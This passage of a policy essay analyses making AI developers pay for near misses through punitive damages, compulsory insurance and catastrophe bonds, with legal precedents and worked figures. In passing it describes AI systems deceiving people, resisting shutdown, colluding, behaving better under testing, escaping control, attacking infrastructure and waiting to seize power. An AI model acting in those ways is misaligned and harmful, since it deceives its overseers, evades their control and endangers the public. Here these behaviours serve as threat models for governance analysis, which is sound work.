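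Weil also points out that everyone who wants to reduce AI risk has to estimate it. A regulator deciding how strict to be must weigh the cost of a rule against the harm it prevents, and must do so earlier than a jury would and with less information. The regulator must also know which precautions work, whereas a jury needs only the size of the risk. This is a fair reply to people who prefer regulation, but it doesn't make the jury's estimate easier. A regulator can require a cheap and obviously useful safeguard without deciding whether the chance of extinction is 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 10 million. A jury using Weil's formula would have to choose, and its choice would change the award a hundredfold.

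### How tests could supply the number

Weil proposes to estimate N with model evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it tends to behave. Experts would list the ways the model could cause an uninsurable catastrophe. For each of these pathways, one set of tests would estimate the probability that the model is capable of it, and another would estimate the probability that the model would do it if it could. Multiplying the two probabilities by the harm gives the expected harm from that pathway, and adding up the expected harm from all pathways gives N.

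This example uses invented probabilities for two pathways, each of which would kill a million people and do $10 trillion of harm. In the first, a criminal uses the model to make a pathogen. There is a 2% chance that the model could give enough help and a 1% chance that, if it could, someone would succeed in using it that way, so the expected harm is $2 billion. In the second, the model escapes its operators' control and attacks critical infrastructure. There is a 5% chance that the model is capable of this and a 0.1% chance that, if it is, it would do it. This adds $500 million, which brings N to $2.5 billion.

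Weil calls such a sum a lower bound, because experts will not think of every pathway. They could also look for more general warning signs, such as a tendency to seek power, deceive people, resist being shut down or collude with other AI systems. The accident can help them decide which pathways to study, but it should not change their estimates of how likely each one was.

The second set of tests suits loss of control better than misuse. Testers can watch what a model does when it has an opportunity to escape, but they cannot learn from it how many people want to make a pathogen, how competent those people are, or whether the police would catch them first. However, a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would, which would make the estimate for loss of control too low.

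The size of the harm may be easier to estimate than its probability. Carpenter (2026) notes in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* that the federal government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. If insurers had already estimated what a particular attack on the power grid would cost, a jury could use that figure. The jury would still need to know how likely the attack had become because of the model.

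### One bill for misuse and misalignment

N includes catastrophes from both misuse and misalignment, because the developer created both risks by releasing the model, and victims of either would be unable to collect damages. In this respect, Weil's proposal is more cause-neutral than the rules that decide whether a victim can sue.

In the last example, better screening of customers might halve both the ordinary harm from misuse and the $2 billion pathogen risk. This would reduce N by 40%, so the elasticity for misuse injuries is 0.8. Better containment might halve both the ordinary harm from runaway agents and the $500 million risk. This would reduce N by 10%, so the elasticity for runaway-agent injuries is 0.2. For the same loss, a victim of misuse would receive four times as much in punitive damages as a victim of a runaway agent. If the developer expected equal amounts of ordinary harm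 from each cause, it would expect to pay $2 billion in punitive damages for misuse and $500 million for loss of control, which equals the catastrophic risk from each.

The developer would have a reason to guard against loss of control even if criminals caused all its near misses. Better containment would reduce N from $2.5 billion to $2.25 billion, and a court would use the lower figure in every case, including misuse cases. But the court would have to notice the containment and credit the developer for it.

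A victim must first win an ordinary claim for compensation, and the cause of the harm again affects whether they can. In *Liability for AI Harms*, a podcast interview by The Cognitive Revolution, Weil treats misuse quite differently from misalignment when deciding who is liable. If courts made developers strictly liable for harm by runaway agents but not for harm by criminals who misuse AI, many near misses from misuse would lead to no award. The formula could make up for this by counting in CT only the harm that the developer expects to pay for. CT would then be smaller, so each successful plaintiff would receive more and the developer would still expect to pay N.

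### Hanson's checklist

The economist Robin Hanson had already proposed a similar scheme in the blog post *Foom Liability*, which Weil's paper cites. "Foom" is slang for an AI improving itself so fast that it escapes human control before anyone can react. Hanson is less worried about this than many people, and wanted a policy that would help a lot if the danger is real and do little harm if it isn't.

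Hanson argues for charging owners for near misses because many things have to go wrong in a foom. The AI must find a huge and secret way to improve itself, acquire its own goals, change those goals radically, and hide all this from its owners until they can no longer stop it. For every case in which all of these happen, there should be many in which only some do. For example, the AI might try to hide its plans and fail, or break free without being able to do much damage. If owners pay more the closer they come to the full scenario, they will also work to avoid the worst case.

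Hanson would make owners strictly liable, require insurance from those who might owe more than they have, and set damages by a fixed formula:

D = (M + H) × F^k

Here D is the total the owner pays and H is the harm to the victims. M and F are numbers for policymakers to choose, with M above zero and F above one. Hanson writes N for the exponent, but k avoids confusion with Weil's N. It is the number of the following conditions that contributed to the harm:

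- the AI was improving itself
- it acted as an agent
- it could do a wide range of tasks
- it deceived people intentionally
- its owner monitored it negligently
- its values changed greatly
- it fought its owner for control of itself
- it stole other people's property

Because of M, an owner pays a substantial amount even for an alarming incident that did little harm. Each condition that the incident meets multiplies the bill by F. If M is $1 million and F is 3, the owner would pay $99 million for the drug trial, which caused $10 million of harm and met two conditions (it involved an agent that deceived people). For an incident that caused the same harm but met all eight conditions, the owner would pay $72 billion.

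A jury using this formula doesn't have to estimate the probability of extinction. Hanson told Weil that the formula was meant to limit the discretion of judges and juries. Weil doubts it would limit their discretion much, because many of the conditions are matters of degree. In the drug trial, jurors could disagree about whether the system could do a wide range of tasks and whether relying on another AI to monitor it was negligent. If they decided that both conditions applied, the damages would rise ninefold, to $891 million.

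Weil also finds it arbitrary to give every condition the same weight. An AI that fights its owner for control seems more alarming than one that steals, but both multiply the damages by F. Someone who thinks extinction is likely will still want a much larger F than someone who thinks it is nearly impossible, so policymakers would have to settle that disagreement in advance, whereas Weil leaves it to the jury.

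Hanson's checklist covers loss of control but largely ignores misuse. If a criminal used an obedient model to make a pathogen that killed a few people but could have killed millions, most of the conditions would be absent, because the AI would not have changed its values, fought its owner or stolen anything. Under the formula, the developer would therefore pay relatively little for an obvious near miss.

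Filan suggested looking for a simple rule like Hanson's that gives roughly the same results as Weil's formula. Weil liked the idea, but in 2024 did not think anyone knew enough to write such a rule. It would have to use quantities that a jury can estimate more easily than the chance of extinction. Experts could present the rule to a jury as evidence, and a legislature could make it binding, though judges would be unlikely to do so on their own.

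## Would courts award near-miss damages, and would they deter?

American courts would probably refuse to award near-miss damages today. In most states, plaintiffs can collect punitive damages only if the defendant acted with malice or recklessness. On AXRP, Weil compared recklessness to gross negligence, a lapse so bad that even a normal unreasonable person would have avoided it. A court may not consider a developer even careless for releasing a model with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe.

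Weil thinks courts should drop the requirement but doesn't expect them to. Polinsky and Shavell made the economic case for doing so in 1998, but courts did not follow them. On a rival view, punitive damages express society's disapproval, so it seems wrong to impose them on a company that did nothing outrageous.

Some near misses would meet the existing test. If Hugging Face sued OpenAI and proved what California alleges about OpenAI's testing, a jury could well find the company reckless, though the Constitution would still limit the award.

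### Four Supreme Court cases

The Supreme Court interprets the Due Process Clause as forbidding "grossly excessive" punitive damages. The best precedent for Weil is *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp.* (1993), in which an oil and gas company had used a worthless deed to try to escape paying royalties. The jury awarded $10 million in punitive damages, 526 times the compensation, and the Court let the award stand. In the leading opinion, which did not have a majority, the justices reasoned that the scheme would have cost the plaintiffs far more if it had worked. They quoted West Virginia's highest court, which had said that a jury could reasonably make a man pay thousands of dollars for firing a gun into a crowd, even if he broke only a $10 pair of glasses. That court had also listed "really stupid defendants who could have caused a great deal of harm" as one of three types in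 recent punitive damages cases.

Later cases give much less support for near-miss damages. In *BMW of North America, Inc. v. Gore* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court held that $2 million in punitive damages was grossly excessive for a man who lost $4,000 because BMW had not told him that his new car's paint had been repaired. A company is entitled to fair notice of how severe a penalty may be, so judges consider how reprehensible the conduct was and how the award compares with the plaintiff's actual or potential harm and with civil penalties for similar conduct. The Court also held that a state may not punish a company for conduct that was lawful where it occurred and had no effect on the state's residents, or use punitive damages to impose its own policy on the whole country.

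A near-miss award would give developers little notice, since a company could not predict whether a jury would charge it $8 billion or $800 billion for the same risk of extinction. An award might also exceed a single state's authority. If a California court may protect only Californians, damages for a one-in-a-million risk to 39 million people would be $390 million, compared with the $80 billion that Weil's method gives for the whole world.

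In *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Campbell* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court held that $145 million in punitive damages was excessive where the compensation was $1 million. The insurer had refused to settle claims against a customer for his $50,000 policy limit, exposing him to a much larger verdict. The Court set no fixed maximum, but it said that few punitive awards will be constitutional if they significantly exceed a single-digit multiple of the compensation. When the compensation is substantial, the limit may be punitive damages equal to it. A higher ratio may be acceptable if a particularly egregious act did little economic damage.

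The ratio of punitive to compensatory damages in Weil's drug trial is 200 to 1. At 9 to 1, punitive damages for all 100 patients would total $90 million, or 4.5% of the $2 billion Weil wants to charge. At 1 to 1, they would total $10 million.

*State Farm* also undermines the theory behind the proposal. Utah's supreme court had defended the award partly on the ground that the insurer's secretive conduct would be punished in at most one case in 50,000. For Polinsky and Shavell, a low chance of punishment is the main reason to increase an award. The Supreme Court answered that it had little to do with the harm these plaintiffs had suffered. (Polinsky had joined a brief on the insurer's side.)

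The most direct obstacle is the U.S. Supreme Court's 5–4 decision in *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007). A smoker's widow had won $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages after her lawyer asked the jury to think about all the other smokers in Oregon. The Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for harming people who are not parties to the case. It reasoned that the company cannot defend itself against strangers' claims, and that the jury would have to guess how many victims there were and how badly they were hurt. The Court added that when judges compare an award with "potential harm," they may count only harm the plaintiff might have suffered. It did not decide whether $79.5 million was too much.

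Nearly all of the $2 billion in the drug trial represents harm to people other than the patients. The patients' lawyers could argue that *Williams* concerns injuries a defendant actually caused, and that the developer injured nobody else. Nobody else could sue over a catastrophe that never happened, so the developer would not risk paying for it twice. But a jury would have to guess even more about hypothetical victims than about the smokers in *Williams*, and the Court's definition of potential harm seems to exclude harm to anyone but the plaintiffs.

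The patients could have a stronger case if they relied on the danger to themselves. They might have died in the catastrophe, just as the bullet that broke the glasses could have killed the person wearing them. If a court valued each of their lives at $10 million and ignored how unlikely the catastrophe was, $20 million in punitive damages would be only twice the potential harm. However, the Court in *Gore* spoke of harm "likely to result" from the conduct, and a catastrophe with a 0.2% chance is not likely. If a court discounted for that probability, the potential harm to each patient would be at most $20,000.

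The jury could still hear about the potential catastrophe, because *Williams* allows a plaintiff to show that the defendant's conduct was more reprehensible because it posed a grave risk to the public. Colby (2008, *Yale Law Journal*) asks whether this exception undermines the rule. Its effect in near-miss cases is limited, because the cap on the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages still applies. Evidence of a catastrophic risk might raise a punitive award from twice the compensation to nine times, but not to 200 times.

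### What legislation could change

A state legislature could stop requiring malice or recklessness, either for AI alone or for every tort. It could also make awards include what a life was worth to the person who lost it. Otherwise, as Weil pointed out on AXRP, compensation for a quick and painless extinction would be zero, since there would be no hospital bills, suffering or bereaved relatives. Weil doubts that a court that had accepted the rest of the proposal would follow this logic, but a statute would settle the question.

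With a statute, developers would also know what to expect, which Weil thinks might satisfy much of the Supreme Court's concern about notice. *Gore* supports this, because the Court said there that judges should give "substantial deference" to legislatures' views about the right penalty. Hanson's checklist would give better notice than Weil's formula, since a developer could estimate its bill from the features of an incident without predicting a jury's view of human extinction. Congress could do more than any state, because it can make policy for the whole country.

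If the Due Process Clause forbids a jury to punish a developer for endangering strangers, neither Congress nor a state can authorise the jury to do it by statute. A legislature could instead fine developers for creating catastrophic risks. The government would then be acting for the public, and no private plaintiff would collect on behalf of strangers. But the Constitution also limits fines. The leading opinion in *TXO* cites a 1915 case in which the Court struck down $6,300 of penalties against a telephone company that had acted in good faith and departed from no known standard. A careful developer would cite that case if a state fined it billions of dollars for a risk that nobody knew how to remove.

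Weil told AXRP that tort reform statutes almost always limit liability, with a few exceptions such as wrongful death laws, and that many state legislators were afraid to oppose the technology companies. Weil hopes that politicians will eventually want to do something drastic about AI, and that making developers pay for risk will then look moderate compared with a ban or a pause.

### Fewer near misses, same catastrophe

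Even if courts could award the full amount, developers might respond by preventing near misses without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil admits to worrying about this and relies on the formula's elasticity term to prevent it.

But a developer can prevent the same injury in different ways. In the drug trial, it might correct whatever makes the model deceive people, or only train the model not to lie to patients. Both would protect patients, but only the first would do much to prevent the catastrophe. The elasticity depends on which precaution the court considers, so the court would have to understand what the developer had done to the model.

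Weil's other protection is that the award for a near miss rises as near misses become rarer, provided that the court bases it on the harm expected at release. This stops working when the award exceeds what the developer can pay. In the earlier example, a 10% chance of a $10 billion award meant an expected payment of $1 billion. Suppose a developer with $15 billion reduces the chance of a near miss to 1% without changing the chance of catastrophe. The award rises to $100 billion, but the developer can pay only $15 billion, so its expected payment falls by $850 million, to $150 million.

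### Catastrophes without warning

Some catastrophes may have no near misses at all, and Weil concedes that the proposal would not deter those.

On AXRP, Filan raised a version of this problem with Weil, in which a very capable AI system might either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it, with nothing in between. Weil replied that the proposal depends on developers expecting that a dangerous model will probably have a near miss before it causes a catastrophe. If they respond by making their models safe, no near miss has to happen. A capable system might also reveal that it is dangerous, either because it has narrow goals and does not mind getting caught, as in the drug trial, or because it tries to seize power and fails. Citing Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who studies AI risk, Weil said that a system that expects its developer to change its goals has a reason to act early,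 even if it may fail.

The attack on Hugging Face and the other losses of control that California alleges are evidence that current models produce warnings. They are weak evidence about a model that is better at hiding its intentions, which is the case Filan had in mind. Weil accepts that if near misses are unlikely for some kinds of catastrophe, governments will need other policies for those kinds.

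### When jury errors do not cancel out

Weil responds to doubts about juries by arguing that their mistakes do not matter if they are unbiased. But when probabilities are very small, even mistakes that look balanced can distort the average award. Suppose the true chance of extinction was one in a million, which makes the correct award $80 billion. If half of juries overestimate the chance tenfold and half underestimate it tenfold, they award $800 billion and $8 billion, an average of $404 billion. A developer with only $131 billion would pay an average of $69.5 billion, less than the correct award.

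The Supreme Court also worries about jury bias. In *State Farm* it repeated an earlier warning that jurors who hear about a defendant's wealth may use their verdict to express a bias against big businesses, especially those without a strong local presence. Frontier developers are large, and most American juries would sit far from their headquarters.

The argument that jury errors average out is also a poor answer to the constitutional objection. Weil is concerned with what developers expect to pay on average, but due process protects each defendant from an arbitrary award. A company that loses $800 billion is not helped if another jury would have charged a competitor $8 billion. There may also be too few cases to produce a reliable average, which is why Filan thought ten near misses would be much better than one.

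### Silence and settlements

Near-miss damages would give developers a strong reason to hide incidents. A company would find it much harder to come forward, as OpenAI did after the July attack, if it might then owe billions of dollars for a catastrophe that had not happened. A court could follow Polinsky and Shavell and increase the awards to make up for hidden incidents, but this would give companies even more reason to hide them. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for companies that fail to investigate and disclose, but these would help only when someone eventually found out. Even a disclosed incident produces no plaintiff if it harms nobody outside the company.

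A developer could also pay victims to settle quietly. This need not weaken the incentive much if the settlements reflect what the victims could have won. A patient with an even chance of winning $20.1 million could reasonably hold out for about $10 million, though one who badly needs the money may accept far less. If the settlements are secret, other developers would not learn how the model had failed, and later juries could not easily work out how much harm it had done in total.

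### Safeguards or lawyers?

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, makes four criticisms of Weil's proposal:

- It is an unprecedented use of punitive damages that may violate due process, and it would require a major change across all of tort law.
- Harms that correlate with uninsurable risks may be difficult to find.
- Courts would estimate the correlations in an ad hoc way, with widely varying results, and would not use all the available information.
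- Developers would receive an "oblique and noisy" signal, and might find a powerful legal team a safer investment than safety.

Trout is right about due process, at least for awards as large as Weil wants. The effect on the rest of tort law is a smaller problem. A legislature could limit the change to AI, and Weil expects a broader change to have little effect elsewhere, because regulation often displaces tort law in other fields with catastrophic risks. How hard it is to find correlated harms depends on the kind of catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack could plausibly count as one, but an AI system that behaved perfectly until it could seize power would cause none before then.

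Part of the problem with the signal is that the developer learns the total damages but not which safeguard would have reduced them. After paying $2 billion in damages over the drug trial, it would know that it had taken too much risk, but it would have to guess which improvements the next jury would credit. Trout would prefer the government to charge developers a fee in advance, based on experts' estimates of particular risks. Weil would reply that the developer is better placed than a government to choose the safeguard. That is a good reply if the developer believes that the jury will recognise a real improvement.

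Lawyers are also cheap compared with safeguards, because a developer must pay for safeguards before every release but needs most of its trial lawyers only after a near miss. Suppose the developer of the model with a 10% chance of a near miss and a $10 billion award could halve its chance of losing by spending $50 million on lawyers after a near miss. The lawyers would cost $5 million on average and cut its expected punitive payment from $1 billion to $500 million. The developer would then reject a $600 million safeguard that removed the whole catastrophic risk, which it would have bought if it were certain to lose in court. It would still buy the same safeguard for $200 million. Good lawyers therefore weaken the incentive to buy safeguards, especially expensive ones, but don't eliminate it.

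### Who should receive the money?

Punitive damages usually go to the plaintiff, which is hard to justify even in ordinary cases. Encarnacion (2022) discusses a badly injured man in Texas who won $1 million in compensation and $2 million in punitive damages. The most widely accepted reasons for punitive damages may explain why the defendant should pay the $2 million, but Encarnacion argues that they do not explain why the plaintiff should keep any of it. It is much harder to justify giving a patient $20 million because of a danger to the whole world.

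Catherine Sharkey proposes a different use for the money. *Punitive Damages as Societal Damages* (Sharkey 2003) distinguishes specific harms to people outside the lawsuit from diffuse harms to society. According to a summary by the International Center for Law & Economics, Sharkey would separate the part of an award that punishes the defendant from the part that compensates for social harms that ordinary damages do not cover. *Punitive Damages Transformed into Societal Damages* (Sharkey 2021) recommends paying this compensation into funds set up by statutes, courts or settlements.

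A near miss does not fit the theory neatly, because society has not yet suffered the harm. But the people the developer endangered would benefit if the damages paid for research that made the next model safer. Sharkey also suggests that treating punitive damages as societal damages would affect how courts review their size. A developer might then be less able to rely on the single-digit ratio. It could still object, as Philip Morris did, that it had no chance to defend itself against the claims of people who were not in court.

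Weil assumed that an AI safety fund would require legislation, but at least one court has set up a similar fund without it. In 2002, according to the legal website FindLaw, Ohio's supreme court took $20 million, less lawyers' fees, from a $30 million punitive award against an insurer that had refused in bad faith to pay for cancer treatment. The court gave the money to a cancer research fund it had created for the purpose.

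A fund would make quiet settlements more attractive, however. Suppose the fund takes $15 million of each patient's $20 million in punitive damages, so that a patient who wins keeps $5.1 million, including compensation. Even a patient certain to win would be better off settling for $6 million. The developer would save more than $14 million, and the fund would receive nothing. To prevent this, a statute would have to give the fund a share of settlements as well as verdicts, or let the fund reject settlements. Patients would also need to keep enough of the award to make a difficult lawsuit worthwhile, because the fund would receive nothing if they didn't sue.

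### Do misuse and loss of control give equal warning?

Misuse and loss of control probably differ in how often they produce near misses, although there are no good figures for either. Many people try to misuse models, but most lack the skill to cause a catastrophe, so several clumsy attacks are likely before a successful one. But a clumsy attack leads to punitive damages only if it injures someone who can sue. If the police arrest a would-be poisoner before he hurts anyone, there is no plaintiff, however many people he could have killed.

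The number of near misses depends more on the model's own abilities in loss of control than in misuse. Less capable agents fail often and visibly, as OpenAI's did. A more capable agent might wait until it could succeed, so near misses could become rarer as the danger increases. Better models may also help criminals succeed more often, but they will not make thousands of unconnected criminals all wait for the right moment. So with the most capable models, there will probably be less warning of loss of control than of misuse.

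Weil's formula makes up for the difference by setting a higher award for the rarer kind of near miss, but this works only if the developer can pay. Suppose misuse and loss of control each create $1 billion of expected catastrophic harm, but the chance of a near miss is 50% for misuse and 1% for loss of control. The right award is then $2 billion for a near miss from misuse and $100 billion for one from loss of control. A developer with $20 billion would expect to pay $1 billion for misuse but only $200 million for loss of control, so it would spend up to $1 billion to remove the first risk but no more than $200 million to remove the second.

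The constitutional limits would make the imbalance worse. If each near miss did $50 million of harm and courts allowed nine times that amount, the developer would owe $450 million in punitive damages for a near miss of either kind. It would expect to pay $225 million for misuse and $4.5 million for loss of control, although the two catastrophic risks are equal.

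## What compulsory insurance adds

Compulsory insurance laws would forbid companies to train or release certain models unless an insurer had promised to pay part of any damages, much as nearly every American state forbids people to drive without insurance. A developer that could never pay $100 billion after a near miss may still be able to afford an annual premium.

The law has to require developers to buy liability insurance, because those with too little money to compensate their victims have the least reason to buy it. If a developer with $5 billion causes a $200 billion disaster, its owners lose the $5 billion whether or not they bought a policy that pays the victims another $20 billion.

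When a developer has to buy insurance, the people it harms can collect from the insurer as well as the developer. The insurer could lose $20 billion, so it charges a risky developer more than a safe one, and the developer starts paying for the risk before any disaster happens. Because its money stays at risk until the policy ends, the insurer can also insist on inspecting the developer, demand particular safeguards, or refuse to renew the policy, in which case the developer has to stop.

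Without insurance, Ramakrishnan's $5 billion developer, which might do $200 billion of harm, adopts only the basic safety regime. Suppose the law requires it to carry $20 billion of cover and the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay out. Moving to the advanced regime costs the developer another $40 million and cuts the risk from 1% to 0.5%. With $25 billion at stake instead of $5 billion, that cut saves it $125 million in premiums and expected losses, so it makes the move. It still rejects the comprehensive regime, which would cost a further $150 million but save only a further $100 million. The law would have to require more than $32.5 billion of cover to change that decision, well above the $20 billion that Trout takes as the limit.

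An insurer pays only what its client owes, so insurance has the same gaps as liability. If courts will not make a developer pay for a stranger's lost income, the insurer has no reason to include that loss in the premium. A draft California report suggested that insurance alone would make AI companies pay for the harm they cause. The Institute for Law & AI published comments in reply, arguing that insurance probably won't work without liability.

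### Moral hazard and adverse selection

Insurance can also make a company less careful because the insurer will pay for the accident, a problem economists call moral hazard. For example, a developer could spend $3 million on testing to cut the chance of a $100 million accident from 15% to 10%. If an insurer covers the whole loss for a fixed premium of $10 million, testing saves the developer nothing. The developer therefore skips the tests, and the insurer's expected payout is $15 million instead of $10 million.

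The insurer could offer a $5 million discount for testing, but it would have to check that the tests took place and were good enough. It could instead set a deductible, the first part of any loss, which the developer pays itself. Here the deductible would have to exceed $60 million to make testing worthwhile, leaving less than $40 million of insurance. Or the insurer could make testing a condition of cover and refuse to pay if the developer had lied about it. Baker and Swedloff, in *Regulation by Liability Insurance*, count seven kinds of tool that insurers use against such problems, including pricing, contract terms and claims handling.

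When insurance is voluntary, safer developers may choose not to buy it, a problem called adverse selection. Suppose half of all developers each expect to owe $10 million a year in damages and the other half $30 million, and the insurer can't tell them apart. It has to charge everyone about $20 million. The safer half leave because the premium is twice what they expect to owe, and the premium then rises to $30 million. A legal duty to insure keeps the safer companies in, but they then help pay for the others' accidents and don't get a lower premium for their own care.

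Both problems arise because the client knows more than the insurer. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that insurers can't see which models their clients run, what they use them for or whether the promised controls exist.

Trout cites research finding that overconfident people tend to buy too little insurance. If insurance were voluntary, the frontier AI founders who most underestimate their own risks might therefore go without it, leaving them with no insurer to correct their estimates. Compulsory insurance would require them to have one.

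### When insurers reduce harm

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Trout examines when insurers prevent more harm than moral hazard causes. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, or AIUC, a startup that sells AI insurance but did not fund the research.) Trout concludes that insurance can improve on liability only if something is already making companies too careless, such as limited assets, a race for customers or optimism. Whether it does then depends on the kind of risk and the kind of insurer.

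Studies of pollution suggest that insurance has reduced rare, expensive accidents such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks, but has helped only a little with frequent, minor pollution and in some cases has made it worse. An insurer that could lose a large sum on one client has good reason to send engineers to help prevent an accident. When an insurer has thousands of small policies, it is cheaper to wait for claims and adjust prices.

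Car insurance has a mixed record on safety. American drivers who let their insurer monitor them in the hope of a discount became 30% safer. But a study of traffic deaths found strong evidence of moral hazard. Car insurers have also paid for crash tests and lobbied for compulsory airbags, which no driver would do alone.

*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) adds the example of workplace accidents. American states made employers clearly liable for them in the 1910s, insurers sent in inspectors and safety engineers, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Machines and working practices also improved over that period, so it is hard to say how much of the decline insurers caused.

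Most of the success stories involve mutuals, which are insurers owned by their policyholders. A mutual's members pay for each other's accidents, so they have a reason to watch each other, and they know the industry well enough to notice a dangerous shortcut. Insurers that serve a single industry also do well. The insurers of American nuclear plants, for instance, employ nuclear engineers and inspect the plants.

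Insurers can price a danger with very little data, provided they have thought of it. Life insurers plan for epidemics and came through COVID-19 fairly well. Insurers that covered businesses for lost trade had not realised that a pandemic could close their clients down, and they lost heavily. So a developer may owe damages for a kind of accident that no one imagined, and it could not have learned of that risk from its premium.

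### Repairing damage or preventing it

*Outsourcing Regulation*, an influential statement of the optimistic view, argues that private insurers are better than government in some fields at collecting the information needed to set safety standards. The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in 2022 that most of what insurers do is reduce risks that insurance itself creates. An insurer's inspections, for example, may only offset the carelessness that its own policy encouraged. Its clients might then have fewer accidents than they would without inspections, but still more than they would without insurance.

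Competition further weakens an insurer's incentive to teach clients to be safer. If one insurer spends money on this, a rival can offer the safer client a lower premium without paying for the teaching.

Schwarcz has since applied these doubts to AI with Josephine Wolff, who has written a history of cyber insurance. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), they expect that insurers will neither model AI risks accurately nor get developers to reduce them. They found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover instead of security. The insurers asked little of their clients and routinely reimbursed ransoms, which may have helped to finance more attacks. Some also supplied lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked company, in case a plaintiff used them as evidence of negligence. This reduced what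 the insurer might have to pay but left the client less able to prevent the next attack.

Trout accepts much of this but thinks cyber insurers have improved. They now scan their clients' systems continuously and require basic protections such as multi-factor authentication. Their overall pricing has also been sound. In 2017, the year of the destructive NotPetya attack, American cyber insurers paid out only about a third of their premiums in claims. But an insurer can collect enough in premiums overall while charging careful and careless clients the same.

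Trout argues that even crude pricing would help, because a premium based only on a company's size and how widely it deploys its models still makes risky activity expensive. Suppose the insurer charged Ramakrishnan's developer a flat $200 million for its $20 billion of cover. The developer would go back to the basic regime, since better safety would no longer lower its premium. But releasing the model would cost it $260 million instead of $60 million, so it would give up any release that earned less than $260 million.

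Abraham and Schwarcz accept that specialised insurers can reduce losses, and Trout accepts that ordinary insurers often don't. So the argument about frontier AI is mostly over whether a government could bring specialised insurers into existence.

### A large policy for a few catastrophes

Trout thinks insurers could do a lot of good in frontier AI but that a badly written law would waste the opportunity. If the law required many companies to carry about $100 million of cover for all sorts of harm, insurers would exclude catastrophes and wait for data on the rest. The largest developers would use captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. A captive leaves the risk with the same owners, with no independent check.

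Trout would instead require only the few developers at the frontier to buy insurance, and only for named catastrophes. Each policy would cover roughly $2 billion or more and come from a financially strong insurer other than a captive. After talking with insurers, Trout expected a few of them to offer up to a few hundred million dollars of cover, for a yearly premium of 6–10% of that amount. Probably no one would sell cover much above $500 million. The developers could then form a mutual insurer. If they refused, the government could make insurers set up a joint underwriting association, a pool that shares a risk none of them would take alone.

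A $2 billion policy is small compared with the harm in question. Ramakrishnan's developer already has $5 billion at stake, and adding the policy would make the advanced regime worth $35 million to the developer, less than its $40 million cost. The insurer would have little reason to insist on the advanced regime, which would reduce the insurer's expected payout by only $10 million.

The policy is more useful when a founder underestimates the danger. Suppose the founder thinks every risk is a tenth of its true size. Without insurance, the founder expects the basic regime to cost $10 million and save the company only $5 million, and so spends nothing on safety. An insurer that knew the true risk would take $20 million off the premium for the basic regime, and the founder would adopt it. Trout also expects a single insurer to pay for safety research that would help all its clients but that no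 developer has enough reason to fund alone.

Having one insurer for a whole industry has a drawback. If one developer adopts a better safeguard, the others may look negligent for lacking it, so an insurer that covers all of them could save money by discouraging the improvement. This is one of Trout's reasons for preferring strict liability for the insured catastrophes.

### Insurers as judges of risk

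Several recent proposals would have the government license private organisations to verify that frontier models are safe. Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, objects that developers would usually choose and pay their own verifier. A verifier that wants repeat business would then have a reason to be lenient, as rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies that issued securities chose the agencies that rated those securities.

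Weil would give the job of verification to insurers, who lose money if their assessments are too generous. They could hire the same specialists that a separate verifier would. Weil's precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, whose mark appears on billions of products. It began in 1894 with the support of fire insurers, who needed honest tests of electrical equipment because they paid when buildings burned down.

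Each policy would last a year and cover everything a developer does, rather than a single model. The insurer would reassess the risk when the developer began a new frontier training run, released a model's weights or found capabilities beyond those it had tested for. The insurer would charge more for models that are hard to evaluate, so developers could save money by letting outsiders examine them. This would partly offset the incentive liability gives developers not to look for danger.

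But developers would still choose their insurer. An insurer trying to win a new market may charge too little, and the person who approved the policy may have changed jobs before the claims arrive. Weil also concedes that for the most extreme catastrophes, an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor, because it would go bankrupt too. Weil would therefore make insurers publish their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of the risks that premiums don't reflect.

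Weil also wants the required amount of cover to rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. This makes sense, because a model that can help design a pathogen could do far more harm than one that can't. It also works fairly well whatever the cause of the harm, since the same ability makes a model more dangerous both in a criminal's hands and out of anyone's control. Weil says the government could set the minimum without being able to judge which models are safe. But if the law required $2 billion of cover for models that can help design a pathogen and $200 million for those that can't, somebody would have to decide which kind a new model was. If the insurer decided, it would also be deciding how much insurance its client had to buy.

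Annual policies are a poor fit for models that anyone can download. They generally cover either incidents that happen during the year or claims made during it. If a developer publishes a model's weights, goes bankrupt and stops paying premiums, neither kind of policy would pay for harm a criminal does with the model three years later. The law could close this gap by making developers buy several years of cover before they release the weights.

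### Catastrophe bonds

Reti and Weil's *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026) proposes raising money outside the insurance industry through AI catastrophe bonds, modelled on the bonds that insurers use to share the cost of hurricanes and earthquakes. Hedge funds and other investors would put money into a company created to hold it in safe assets, and the developer would pay them a yearly coupon, similar to an insurance premium. If a defined catastrophe happened, some or all of the money would go towards the damage and the investors would lose it. Because the money would already be set aside, payment would not depend on whether an insurer could still pay after a catastrophe.

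Reti and Weil estimate that investors in the bonds would expect to lose 2% of their money a year. Because the risk is new and hard to model, investors would also want a premium of four to six times that expected loss, for a total coupon of 10–14%. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, they could support about $350–500 million of bonds. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to $3–5 billion within years, especially if regulators made the bonds compulsory.

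Each developer's coupon would depend partly on a safety index compiled from independent tests and audits. If the coupon followed the formula above, a developer that halved its expected loss to 1% would save $5 million to $7 million a year on $100 million of bonds. The expected payout would fall by only $1 million, so the high price of the bonds increases the reward for safety. The saving is still small compared with the $40 million that the advanced regime costs in Ramakrishnan's example.

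The bond also needs a trigger, a rule that says when the investors lose their money. Reti and Weil consider three:

- A court awards damages. This is accurate but slow.
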